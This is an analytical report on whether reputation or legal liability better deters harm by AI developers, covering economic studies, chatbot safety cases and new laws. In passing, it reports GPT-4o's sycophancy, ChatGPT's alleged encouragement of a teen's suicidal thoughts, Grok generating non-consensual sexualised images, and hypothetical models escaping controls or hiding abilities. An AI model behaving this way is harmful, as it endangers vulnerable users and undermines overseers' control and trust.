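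Three sources support the same conclusion, and there is a plausible reason for it. I am quite confident that companies lose more reputation by harming people who do business with them than by harming strangers, but less confident that they lose none by harming strangers.

### What this means for AI

An AI assistant that leaks a law firm's documents hurts the customer who bought it. Other law firms will worry that their own documents could leak, so the developer will probably lose several times what it pays in damages. Studies of data breaches also found that this kind of failure led to losses well above the out-of-pocket costs.

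A developer that misled investors about what its models could do, or about how safely it had tested them, would most closely resemble the companies with false accounts. It might face the heaviest reputational penalty, partly because of its lenders. The American study found that companies with more debt lost more, and many AI developers need enormous amounts of outside money to buy computing power.

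When a fraudster clones someone's voice, the victim is a third party, and buyers of the cloning tool see no defect in it because it worked as intended. We should therefore expect a reputational penalty close to zero, so the developer will have little financial reason to prevent the fraud unless the law provides one.

AI agents that break into another company's systems also harm a third party, but they give the developer's customers reason to worry. A bank that has given the same agents access to its accounts has reason to fear that the developer can't control them there either. Reputation should therefore do more to prevent a loss of control than to prevent misuse, even when the immediate victims of both are strangers, though no event study has tested this yet.

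This affects how large legal penalties should be. Wehrly, who worked on both pollution studies, starts from the principle that a company's expected penalties should add up to the harm it does to society. Suppose a failure does $100 million of harm and is certain to be discovered. If the victims are customers and the company will lose $80 million in future business, a legal penalty of $20 million is enough. If the victims are strangers and no customer leaves, the legal penalty has to be the full $100 million. If the chance of discovery were only one in five, the penalty would have to be $500 million. A VoxEU column on the British findings also concludes that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties.

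Legal penalties show little sign of working this way. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of the pollution research, found little that explained why some polluters paid larger penalties than others, and the penalties weren't significantly related to company size. A manager who can't predict a penalty may still fear it, but will find it hard to decide how much to spend on avoiding it.

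### Do we need product liability as well?

If companies already lose a lot when they hurt their customers, the right to sue them may add little deterrence. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argued this about manufacturers' duty to compensate customers their products injure.

Safety failures can sharply reduce a company's sales. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died in 1982 after taking contaminated capsules. The juice maker Odwalla lost 90% of its sales in 1996 after bacteria in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated without warning. Safety can also attract buyers, which let Volvo charge more for cars with a good safety record.

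Government regulation gives manufacturers a further reason to be careful, so Polinsky and Shavell asked how much lawsuits improve safety beyond what markets and regulators already achieve. They found research on three widely sold products (small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine), and none of it showed that liability measurably improved safety. The two sides in a lawsuit also spend, together, more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. Many victims have insurance that would have covered some of their losses anyway.

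Polinsky and Shavell concluded that liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products. Newspapers and regulators watch these products closely, and the companies that make them have large sales to lose, several product lines to protect and long time horizons. Suleyman makes a very similar argument about Microsoft. But Polinsky and Shavell thought the case for liability was stronger when the people harmed are not the company's customers, such as fishermen ruined by an oil spill.

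Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that the evidence was far too thin to justify abolishing an entire body of law. The few existing studies used rough measures, and aircraft and vaccines are unusual products. An aircraft maker has to prevent crashes whether or not anyone can sue. Research on cars had found that liability contributed to most of the safety improvements studied and sometimes sped them up. In a 1983 study based on interviews with executives of large firms, George Eads and Peter Reuter found that liability influenced product design more than regulation or concern for reputation did, though executives often couldn't tell what changes the law required.

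Goldberg and Zipursky also thought Polinsky and Shavell held courts to a stricter standard than markets. Buyers often learn of a danger late. Defective Firestone tyres, for example, probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall. Buyers may also learn of a danger only because someone sued, so we can't assume the market would work as well without lawsuits. And if markets, regulators and courts do duplicate each other's work, that is as much a reason to abolish regulators as to abolish lawsuits.

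Their last objection was about fairness rather than deterrence. They argued that someone whose toaster catches fire because the manufacturer was careless should be able to hold the manufacturer to account. Polinsky and Shavell had left fairness out of their analysis, as economists usually do, so on this point the two sides were partly answering different questions.

Another weakness of the market examples is that buyers severely punished Tylenol's maker and Audi for harm the companies had probably not caused. A criminal had poisoned the Tylenol capsules, and a government study later attributed the sudden acceleration of Audi's cars to driver error. Customers react to how frightening a story is, so a company can't avoid that penalty just by being careful. A court at least tries to find out whether the product was defective.

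Polinsky and Shavell's conditions favour liability more for AI than for cars or medicines. They accepted that markets respond weakly when harm is small, rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to a product, as many AI harms are. A rejected job applicant may never learn that a model scored her application, and someone who gets subtly bad medical advice may blame the illness. Regulation is also weaker for AI than for medicines, which need approval before sale. The American government's latest agreement with AI developers is only "morally binding". However, chatbots are among the most widely used products in the world, and journalists report their more spectacular failures within hours, so for those failures the case for relying on the market is about as good as it was for Tylenol.

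### Why a lawsuit can be cheaper than a boycott

Polinsky and Shavell counted the cost of lawsuits, but reputational penalties are wasteful too. When customers stop buying from a company that makes a good product, they go without the product and the company loses the sale. *Reputation and Litigation* (Baker and Choi, 2018) compares this waste with the cost of lawsuits.

In one model, a company sells to a series of customers who can't see how much effort it puts into quality. If a product is bad, the company can pay damages it promised in advance, future customers can refuse to buy, or both. The problem is to find the cheapest combination of these penalties that makes effort worthwhile for the company.

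Higher damages lead some customers to sue who otherwise would not have, which adds legal costs. Customers who would have sued anyway also receive more, which increases the company's penalty without adding cases. A boycott, by contrast, can hurt the company more only by stopping more sales.

Suppose that 40 customers sue over a faulty product, each wins $1,000, and each case costs $1,000 to fight. The company pays $40,000 in damages. If the award rises to $1,500 and ten more customers sue, it pays $75,000. The penalty rises by $35,000, but legal costs rise by only $10,000. For a boycott to add the same penalty, customers would have to refuse purchases that would have earned the company $35,000 in profit, and nobody would receive that money, whereas damages go to the victims.

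That last step depends on what the customers do instead. If they buy an equally good product from a rival, the rival earns the profit and very little is wasted. Customers can often do this with coding assistants. Baker and Choi's argument is stronger for office software, which is harder to replace. Customers who can't realistically switch may still be able to sue.

The average legal cost is also a poor guide to whether damages should rise. Polinsky and Shavell's figure of more than a dollar in legal costs per dollar paid covers the whole system, including the cost of starting each case. Once people are suing, larger awards can make companies more careful at little extra legal cost. But higher damages will achieve nothing if no one sues because victims don't know that AI harmed them or can't show which company's model was responsible.

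### When the harm is greater than the company

A company can't pay more than it has, and in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that this weakens legal liability even if courts make no mistakes. A company that could cause more harm than it could pay for will treat the harm as if it equalled its assets, and will therefore take too little care.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has an AI system that could cause $10 trillion of harm. Losses on that scale are plausible, since the International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 would cost the world nearly $14 trillion in lost output. The company can lose at most its own value, which is a tenth of the harm. If a safety measure costs $20 billion and reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to 2%, it lowers the expected harm to society by $100 billion. But it lowers the company's own expected loss by only $10 billion,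 so the company does better to skip it.

Reputational damage doesn't increase the most a company can lose from a disaster, because it draws on the same assets as legal liability. A company worth $1 trillion has that value mainly because investors expect future profits, which it would lose if customers stopped trusting it. If a disaster drives away customers and destroys $600 billion of the company's value, only $400 billion is left for the victims to claim. If the courts take everything first, the company has no future business left to lose.

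This limit makes the ratio of 7.5 irrelevant to the worst cases. A company that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it has no reason to care whether the losses come from its customers or the courts. The same limit applied on a smaller scale to WorldCom, which agreed in 2003 to a penalty of $2.28 billion for its false accounts but, because it was bankrupt, had to pay only $750 million.

Shavell found that negligence works better than strict liability when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts would regard the $20 billion measure as reasonable care, a company that skips it faces a 3% chance of losing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $30 billion. Adopting the measure would free the company from liability even if the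 disaster happened, so it will spend the $20 billion. A company worth only $500 billion would still skip the measure, because its expected loss would be $15 billion.

Negligence rules can therefore give a company with limited wealth a stronger reason to take care. But a court has to know what reasonable care is, and nobody yet knows that for the most advanced AI systems. Reputation rewards care in this way only if customers can tell a careful company that was unlucky from a careless one, which is hard even after an ordinary failure.

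How much a company can lose to legal liability depends more on its worth than its age. Anthropic is a newcomer, but at its expected valuation of about $2 trillion it has far more to lose than most established companies. Small developers have the least to lose, yet they may be able to build or modify a dangerous model with very little money. A large company can also limit its liability by putting a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets, since courts seldom make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts.

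The managers and owners of an AI company would have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their own survival. But those reasons apply to everyone and don't depend on how long customers have trusted the company.

### Speed, proof and candour

Investors react much faster than courts. In the accounting study, shares fell by 25% on the day the first bad news broke, while an average of more than two years passed between the regulators' first and last announcements. Customers can also react before anyone has proved wrongdoing, which helps when evidence is hard to get but is unfair when the company is innocent.

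Companies can also lose reputation for conduct that no law forbids, such as breaking a voluntary promise. Hill (2019), in *Marshalling Reputation to Minimize Problematic Business Conduct*, points out that lawmakers can't describe every kind of harmful behaviour in advance, and that companies may learn from a precise rule how to get round it. She thinks large investors could make reputation a better check on companies by questioning them about their practices before a scandal.

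A heavy reputational penalty gives a company a reason to hide its failures. Alexander and Arlen note that companies may avoid actions that would reveal misconduct if they expect to lose a lot of business as a result. Prosecutors can offset this by reducing penalties for companies that report themselves, but thousands of separate customers can't make the same offer. The fear of losing customers may therefore work against safety when an AI developer is deciding whether to disclose that a model escaped its test environment.

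| | Reputational penalty | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Share prices fall within days, though customers may take years to leave | Cases often take years |
| Proof | None needed, so an innocent company can suffer | Victims or regulators must usually prove harm and its cause, and often fault |
| Size | Several times the legal penalty when a company harms customers or investors | Usually smaller in those cases, and hard to predict |
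| Third parties | Little or none, unless the harm also worries customers | The main penalty, if victims can identify the company responsible |
| Newcomers | Small until they have customers and profits to lose | The same duties as other companies, but often less money to pay with |
| Catastrophe | Can't exceed the company's worth | Has the same limit and draws on the same assets |

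## Did lawsuits or public criticism lead AI companies to add safeguards?

Public criticism and lawsuits may both lead companies to change AI products quickly. Share prices fall within days of a scandal, and although courts take years to rule, a company can respond to a lawsuit on the day it arrives. The table gives the dates for five cases at four companies.

| Case | Harm | First major press report | First lawsuit or official action | Safeguard |
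|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and minors | A 14-year-old died in February 2024 | 23 October 2024 | Lawsuit, 22 October 2024 | Content limits, 22 October 2024; end of open-ended chat, 25 November 2025 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Released 25 April 2025 | About 27 April 2025 | None before the withdrawal | Withdrawal, from 28 April 2025 |
| OpenAI and teenagers | A 16-year-old died on 11 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | Lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | Parental controls, 29 September 2025 |
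| Meta and minors | Start date unclear | 26 April 2025, then 14 August 2025 | Senator's inquiry, 15 August 2025 | Topic limits, 29 August 2025; characters closed to teenagers, announced 23 January 2026 |
| xAI and Grok's images | From late December 2025 | 2 January 2026 | Order from India's government, 2 January 2026 | Paying users only, 9 January 2026; limits on pictures of real people, 14 January 2026 |

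### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI, the start-up founded by the two engineers who left Google over its unreleased chatbot, lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional or famous characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with one of these chatbots. On the day his family sued, the company introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with them, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

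A year later, on 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Nolan (2025) explains in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that teenagers could chat for two hours a day at first, and that the company would shorten this limit over the following weeks. They could still make videos and stories with the characters, and a new system would check users' ages. About 10% of the company's 20 million users were minors, so it was giving up a good deal of activity.

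In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), Character.AI said it was responding to "recent news reports raising questions" and to questions from regulators. It added that open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Futurism's *Scratch That* pointed out that the company never mentioned the lawsuits in its announcement.

eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the restriction as applying from 25 November 2025. But 40 American attorneys general warned in October 2026 that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a future owner could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)).

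### Two changes at OpenAI

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, and the new version was excessively flattering. Users posted examples, including one in which it praised someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as users clicking a thumbs-up. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the measured results looked good. It promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch in future.

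OpenAI never brought back the faulty update it had withdrawn under pressure from customers, but the older GPT-4o could be too agreeable as well. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 that August, users who were attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had used GPT-4o before the April update. His parents' lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling them about these thoughts. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and said it was working on parental controls. It also said recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis weighed heavily on it.

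OpenAI released the controls 34 days later. A parent could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and turn off its voice, memory and image features. Linked teenagers' accounts also got stricter content limits, and OpenAI would alert the parents if it detected signs of acute distress. But a teenager had to agree to the link and could later undo it. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages so it could apply stricter limits without a parent's help.

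These safeguards have lasted, but they haven't ended the lawsuits. Tech Justice Law, a group that represents families, filed three more cases against OpenAI in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued that month, alleging that ChatGPT had coached minors towards self-harm, and that Texas sued nine days later.

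### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and it complied. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 resulting images of child sexual abuse, which a campaign group extrapolated from a sample.

X's safety account at first blamed users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). On 9 January X restricted Grok's image tools on its platform to paying subscribers, which made abusers easier to identify but did not stop the abuse. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation that could lead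 to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue.

On 14 January X said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for paying users. X said it would also block people from generating such pictures where they were illegal. It cited its zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

The safeguard worked poorly. Reuters reporters tested Grok a few weeks later and found that it still produced sexualised pictures of people even after being told that those people had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. According to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026), the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in July to order xAI to build permanent safeguards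 into Grok. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its investigation in October.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

Meta is the established company among the four. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured, but it blocked minors' accounts from sexual role-play with its main assistant.

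That fix was narrow. On 14 August Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal guidelines that still allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta had already deleted those passages after Reuters asked about them, and said they were mistaken. On 29 August, after a senator opened an inquiry and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies, Meta said it was training its chatbots, as an interim measure, not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers.

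In October 2025 Meta promised controls that would let parents block AI characters and see summaries of what their children discussed. The following January it said it would stop teenagers from using the characters until a new version was ready. Meta said this was because the parental controls were unfinished, but a trial in New Mexico over children's safety on its platforms was due to begin about ten days later.

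Meta has since added safeguards to its main assistant, including an alert system from July (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026) and a tool from October that shows parents the topics of their children's chats but not the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026).

### What the dates can't prove

In the first Character.AI case and the Raine case, the lawsuit and the first major article appeared within a day of each other. Lawyers often speak to reporters before they file, so dates alone can't separate the effect of a lawsuit from that of the publicity.

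Character.AI announced new filters on the day of a lawsuit, but the timing doesn't show whether the lawsuit prompted them. The company can't have designed and tested the filters in a few hours, so it must have started earlier. It may have expected a claim, or it may have been planning the filters anyway and chosen that day to announce them.

A company's stated reason for adding a safeguard is weak evidence too, because crediting a lawsuit sounds like an admission of fault. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective. A company can therefore add a safeguard during a lawsuit with fairly little legal risk, but it still has reason to be careful about how it explains the change.

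All five cases also ended in some change. Criticism and lawsuits that achieve nothing get less attention, so we can't judge from these cases how often either works.

Nobody had sued OpenAI over the GPT-4o update, and no regulator had acted, so criticism was enough to make OpenAI withdraw it. But the critics were ChatGPT's own users, and OpenAI could easily go back to the old model.

Character.AI faced heavy criticism in October 2024 but kept offering minors open-ended chat for another year. Most of the new pressure during that year was legal. More families sued, and a judge let the Setzer case proceed. The Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven chatbot companies, and California passed a law on companion chatbots. The day before Character.AI announced its ban, two senators proposed a national ban on AI companions for minors. Legal pressure is the better explanation for the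 timing, though we can't be certain because press coverage also continued.

In January, xAI blocked users from generating degrading pictures only where such pictures were illegal, so this part of its safeguard followed the law. A company worried mainly about its reputation would have had little reason to let people in other countries keep generating them.

### Which pressure worked faster?

Public criticism worked faster. OpenAI began to withdraw its update in three days, and Meta deleted its guidelines before Reuters published them. These changes were easy to make and mostly addressed the specific complaints. Character.AI responded similarly when the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Nolan reports that the company removed it and several others the reporters had flagged, but that didn't stop users from making more.

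Legal pressure came before the more specific rules, meaning those with an age limit, a starting date or a list of features that outsiders can check. The Raines asked the court to order age checks and parental controls, and OpenAI introduced a version of both. They also asked for two more intrusive measures, independent audits and a requirement that ChatGPT end conversations about suicide methods. OpenAI's September controls included neither.

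A settlement over Meta's social media apps, not its chatbots, shows how specific a legal agreement can be. In August 2026 Meta agreed with 52 attorneys general to impose daily time limits that teenagers can't turn off, block its apps at night by default and mute notifications during school hours (Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026)). It immediately urged TikTok and YouTube to do the same, saying that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. That's true, but we would also expect a company that has accepted such limits to say so, because it doesn't want to lose users to its rivals.

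Meta's age and size made no obvious difference. Meta took about five months after the Reuters article to close its characters to teenagers, while Character.AI took a year after the first lawsuit to end open-ended chat. But characters were a minor feature for Meta, and chat was Character.AI's whole business. The newer companies also responded very differently. OpenAI built detailed controls, while xAI first responded by charging for its tool. The comparison includes only one established company, but within it the cost of the change explains more than the company's record does.

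### How the chatbot cases have ended

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the Setzer family's case. She declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage and let claims proceed against Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others on undisclosed terms.

A settlement can compensate a family years sooner than a trial, but it produces no ruling on whether the product was defective. Other developers therefore still don't know what a court would consider reasonable care. The Raine case is unresolved. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

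Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's own statement, blames "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It says the company hoped to complete a sale by early December and would close the platform if no buyer wanted to keep it running. In a court filing quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company cited its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities". Lawsuits were therefore part of the problem, but we can't tell whether the company would have survived without them.

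Character.AI's bankruptcy makes things harder for anyone with a claim against it. American law pauses most lawsuits against a bankrupt company, and people with unsettled claims usually have to share what remains with its other creditors. Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. That would help pay creditors, but it isn't much for a company facing many claims over injuries and deaths.

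### Europe's new liability rules

European law is about to make some of these claims easier. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly counts software as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link unless the company rebuts it. A company can also be liable for a defect that appears after sale if it still controls the software's updates.

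Anyone harmed can claim, including third parties. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses if its AI agent costs them money. The new rules would not change that, but they make a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for injuries, even if another developer built the model.

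Chatbot cases will probably test what the directive covers. Its preamble says that information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's advice is information too, while a victim would reply that the defect is in the software that produced it.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims who had to prove fault, for example in cases of discrimination, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) includes interviews about the gaps this left, including who should pay when an AI agent causes harm during testing, before it is sold. European lawmakers were split in October over whether to revive the rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

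The AI Act, Europe's main law on AI, lets regulators act before anyone is hurt. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches such as failing to assess a model's risks properly. The fines are therefore useful against dangers that customers can't see, provided the Commission finds out about them.

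A European ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in the first week of December, nearly a year after the Grok scandal began. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The Commission's investigation of X under an older law, the Digital Services Act, will provide some evidence on whether the existing rules were enough.

### Will insurers pay for AI harms?

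Insurance can weaken liability rules, because a fully insured company has less to fear from a lawsuit. But since January 2026, many American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and damage (Recamara (2026), in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*).

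Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of such exclusions in force in August. No insurer was offering a replacement through the ordinary state-regulated market. But according to a think-tank report, most policies don't mention AI, so businesses and insurers may end up arguing over who pays (Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, opposes broad exclusions because he thinks they would cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

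An insurance exclusion should make a wealthy company more careful, since it will have to pay for any harm itself, but it can make a small company less careful. Suppose a business with $5 million in assets uses a chatbot that has a 1% chance of causing $20 million of harm, and a $60,000 safety measure would halve that chance. Without insurance, the business can lose at most its $5 million, so the measure reduces its expected loss by only $25,000, and the business is better off skipping it.

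With full insurance, a fair premium would be about $200,000, falling to $100,000 if the business adopted the measure, so spending $60,000 on it would save $100,000. The business has this financial reason to adopt the measure only if the insurer can check that it is in place, because otherwise the premium stays the same. Customers or the law would also have to require the cover, because the business would not choose to pay $200,000 to protect $5 million from a 1% risk.

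These exclusions mainly affect the businesses that use AI, though large developers also have trouble getting enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money to settle claims. A clinic or shop without cover could demand a safer model or a promise that the developer will pay for any harm. A large customer might get that promise, but a small one will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms or stop using the chatbot.

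## Can law hold companies to the safety reputation they claim?

Law and reputation can each make the other work better, though economists often treat them as substitutes. A clinic that buys a chatbot on the developer's standard terms, for example, has to guess how careful the developer is. Legal liability makes that guess matter less by giving a careless developer another reason to improve. A lawsuit or investigation can also show the clinic whether it guessed right.

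### How liability shortens a boycott

*Product Liability versus Reputation* (Ganuza, Gomez and Robles, 2010; final version 2016) models a company that sells to the same customer year after year. The customer can't see how much care the company takes. A careless company always causes an accident, and a careful one occasionally does through bad luck. After an accident, the customer stops buying for a time and then returns. Because the threat of this boycott keeps the company careful, boycotts happen only after bad luck, and both sides lose the trade.

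Suppose the product sells for 100 a year, care costs 60, a careful company has a 10% chance of an accident each year, and next year's profit is worth 0.9 of this year's. Without legal liability, the customer has to threaten a three-year boycott to make care profitable. Now suppose each accident causes 100 in harm and a court makes careless companies pay for it half the time. Carelessness saves 60 but costs 50 in expected damages, so the boycott has to outweigh only the remaining 10, and one year is enough. The customer only needs to know that careless companies can expect to pay, and doesn't have to follow any court case.

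Liability matters even more when companies are racing. If next year's profit is worth only 0.6 as much as this year's, even a permanent boycott isn't enough on its own to make care profitable, but a one-year boycott is enough when combined with the same court.

Court errors weaken this effect. If the court makes careless companies pay only a quarter of the time, the boycott in the first example has to last two years. Penalising careful companies by mistake also weakens it, because that narrows the gap between what careful and careless companies pay and reduces the future profits they would lose in a boycott. Ganuza and colleagues found that a negligence rule, which spares careful companies, shortens boycotts more than strict liability does. But courts will probably make many errors about advanced AI until somebody settles what reasonable care is.

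The model covers only harm to customers, since third parties have no purchases to withhold.

### What lawsuits reveal

Customers usually react to a scandal before they know much about it. Shapira (2016), in *Reputation Through Litigation*, argues that they punish some failures too heavily and others too lightly, partly because the press prefers stories that sell and companies look for scapegoats. A later lawsuit or official investigation can help customers reassess a failure by uncovering emails that show what managers knew and when, and whether it was an isolated mistake or normal practice.

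In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages from New Mexico's case against Meta, in which an employee said Meta's chatbots lacked a parental off-switch because of a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. Meta said the state was quoting selectively. Without the lawsuit, parents would have had only Meta's own account of its controls.

Like Goldberg and Zipursky, Shapira therefore doubts that markets would discipline manufacturers as effectively without lawsuits. His case studies and interviews with litigators, journalists and crisis consultants are enough to accept the mechanism, but not to estimate how large its effect is.

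Settlements often cut the process short. In *Reputation Through Litigation*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of the article, Shapira criticises the SEC for letting companies settle without admitting or denying wrongdoing. Other parents likewise learned less from Character.AI's settlements than they might have from a trial.

### Why a higher fine may not cost more trust

*On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions* (Iacobucci, 2014) showed that a higher fine can either increase or reduce the reputational penalty. In its model, good companies can obey a rule at low cost and bad companies can't. Suppose a company later earns a profit of 100 if customers know it is good, 40 if they know it is bad, and 70 if they can't tell.

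With no fine, no company obeys, so breaking the rule doesn't show whether a company is good or bad, and it costs the company at most 30 in later profit. With a moderate fine, only good companies obey, so breaking the rule identifies a company as bad and costs it 60. With a very heavy fine, even bad companies obey, so obeying doesn't show that a company is good, and a violator would again lose at most 30. If companies vary more widely, the reputational penalty can instead fall and then rise as the fine increases.

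The model more clearly supports catching more violations. Suppose half of all companies are good, all the bad companies and none of the good ones break the rule, and customers learn of a violation only when a regulator punishes it. If regulators catch 10% of violations, a company with a clean record has a 53% chance of being good. If they catch 80%, the chance is 83%. A long clean record is therefore much weaker evidence of restraint if there was little checking.

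### When a promise becomes a legal duty

A company that advertises its safety can create legal duties for itself in several ways under American law.

| Law | Who can act | What they must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ban on deceptive practices | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them | Usually no fine for a first offence; $53,088 for each violation of an earlier order, at the 2025 rate |
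| State consumer protection laws | State attorneys general, and often consumers | Broadly similar, but varies by state | Varies; $10,000 per wilful violation in Florida, for example |
| Securities fraud law | The SEC, prosecutors, and investors who traded the shares | A false or misleading statement important to investors, usually made knowingly or recklessly; investors must also show that it caused their loss | No fixed cap on damages |
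| California's SB 53 | Only the state's attorney general | That a large developer broke its own safety framework or made a materially false statement about it | $1 million per violation |
| Negligence | Anyone harmed, including third parties | That the company was careless and caused the harm | Usually no fixed cap on damages |

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, but its first case against a company often ends without a fine. In 2020 it accused Zoom of exaggerating the encryption on its video calls, and the settlement required better security but no payment. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 was so large because the company had broken an order it accepted in 2012.

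Vague promises are hard to enforce under any of these laws. Suleyman's statement that Microsoft will continue to be careful is probably too general for a court to test. Microsoft has also promised to have independent experts attack certain models before release, which is specific enough to be shown false if the company doesn't do it.

Courts have made a similar distinction in securities cases. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had defrauded investors by publishing an ethics code that its chief executive then broke, because the code stated aspirations. But in 2023 the same court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing misuse of its data as a possibility when Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. An AI developer could face such a claim if it tells investors that a model might escape its controls after one already has. The rules are stricter when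 a company first sells shares to the public, because buyers can sue over a false statement in the registration document without proving intent.

In negligence cases, courts often ask what similar companies do. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a voluntary practice can become evidence of reasonable care once it is common in an industry and experts support it. A developer that skips a test its rivals all perform would then have trouble defending itself, even if it never promised to perform the test. But a company can follow common practice and still be negligent. In a 1932 case, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most tugs had none. The court reasoned that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

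### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to making a frontier developer's safety policy legally binding. It requires developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. These developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the law also protects certain employees who report violations. Their reports may be the only way outsiders learn that a company skipped a test.

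The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows only the attorney general to sue for the penalty. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine of that size won't deter a large developer, so a successful case would matter mainly for what customers and investors learned from it.

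A dispute in February 2026 shows how hard a framework can be to enforce when the company that wrote it can benefit from unclear wording. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous".

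### The FTC inquiry

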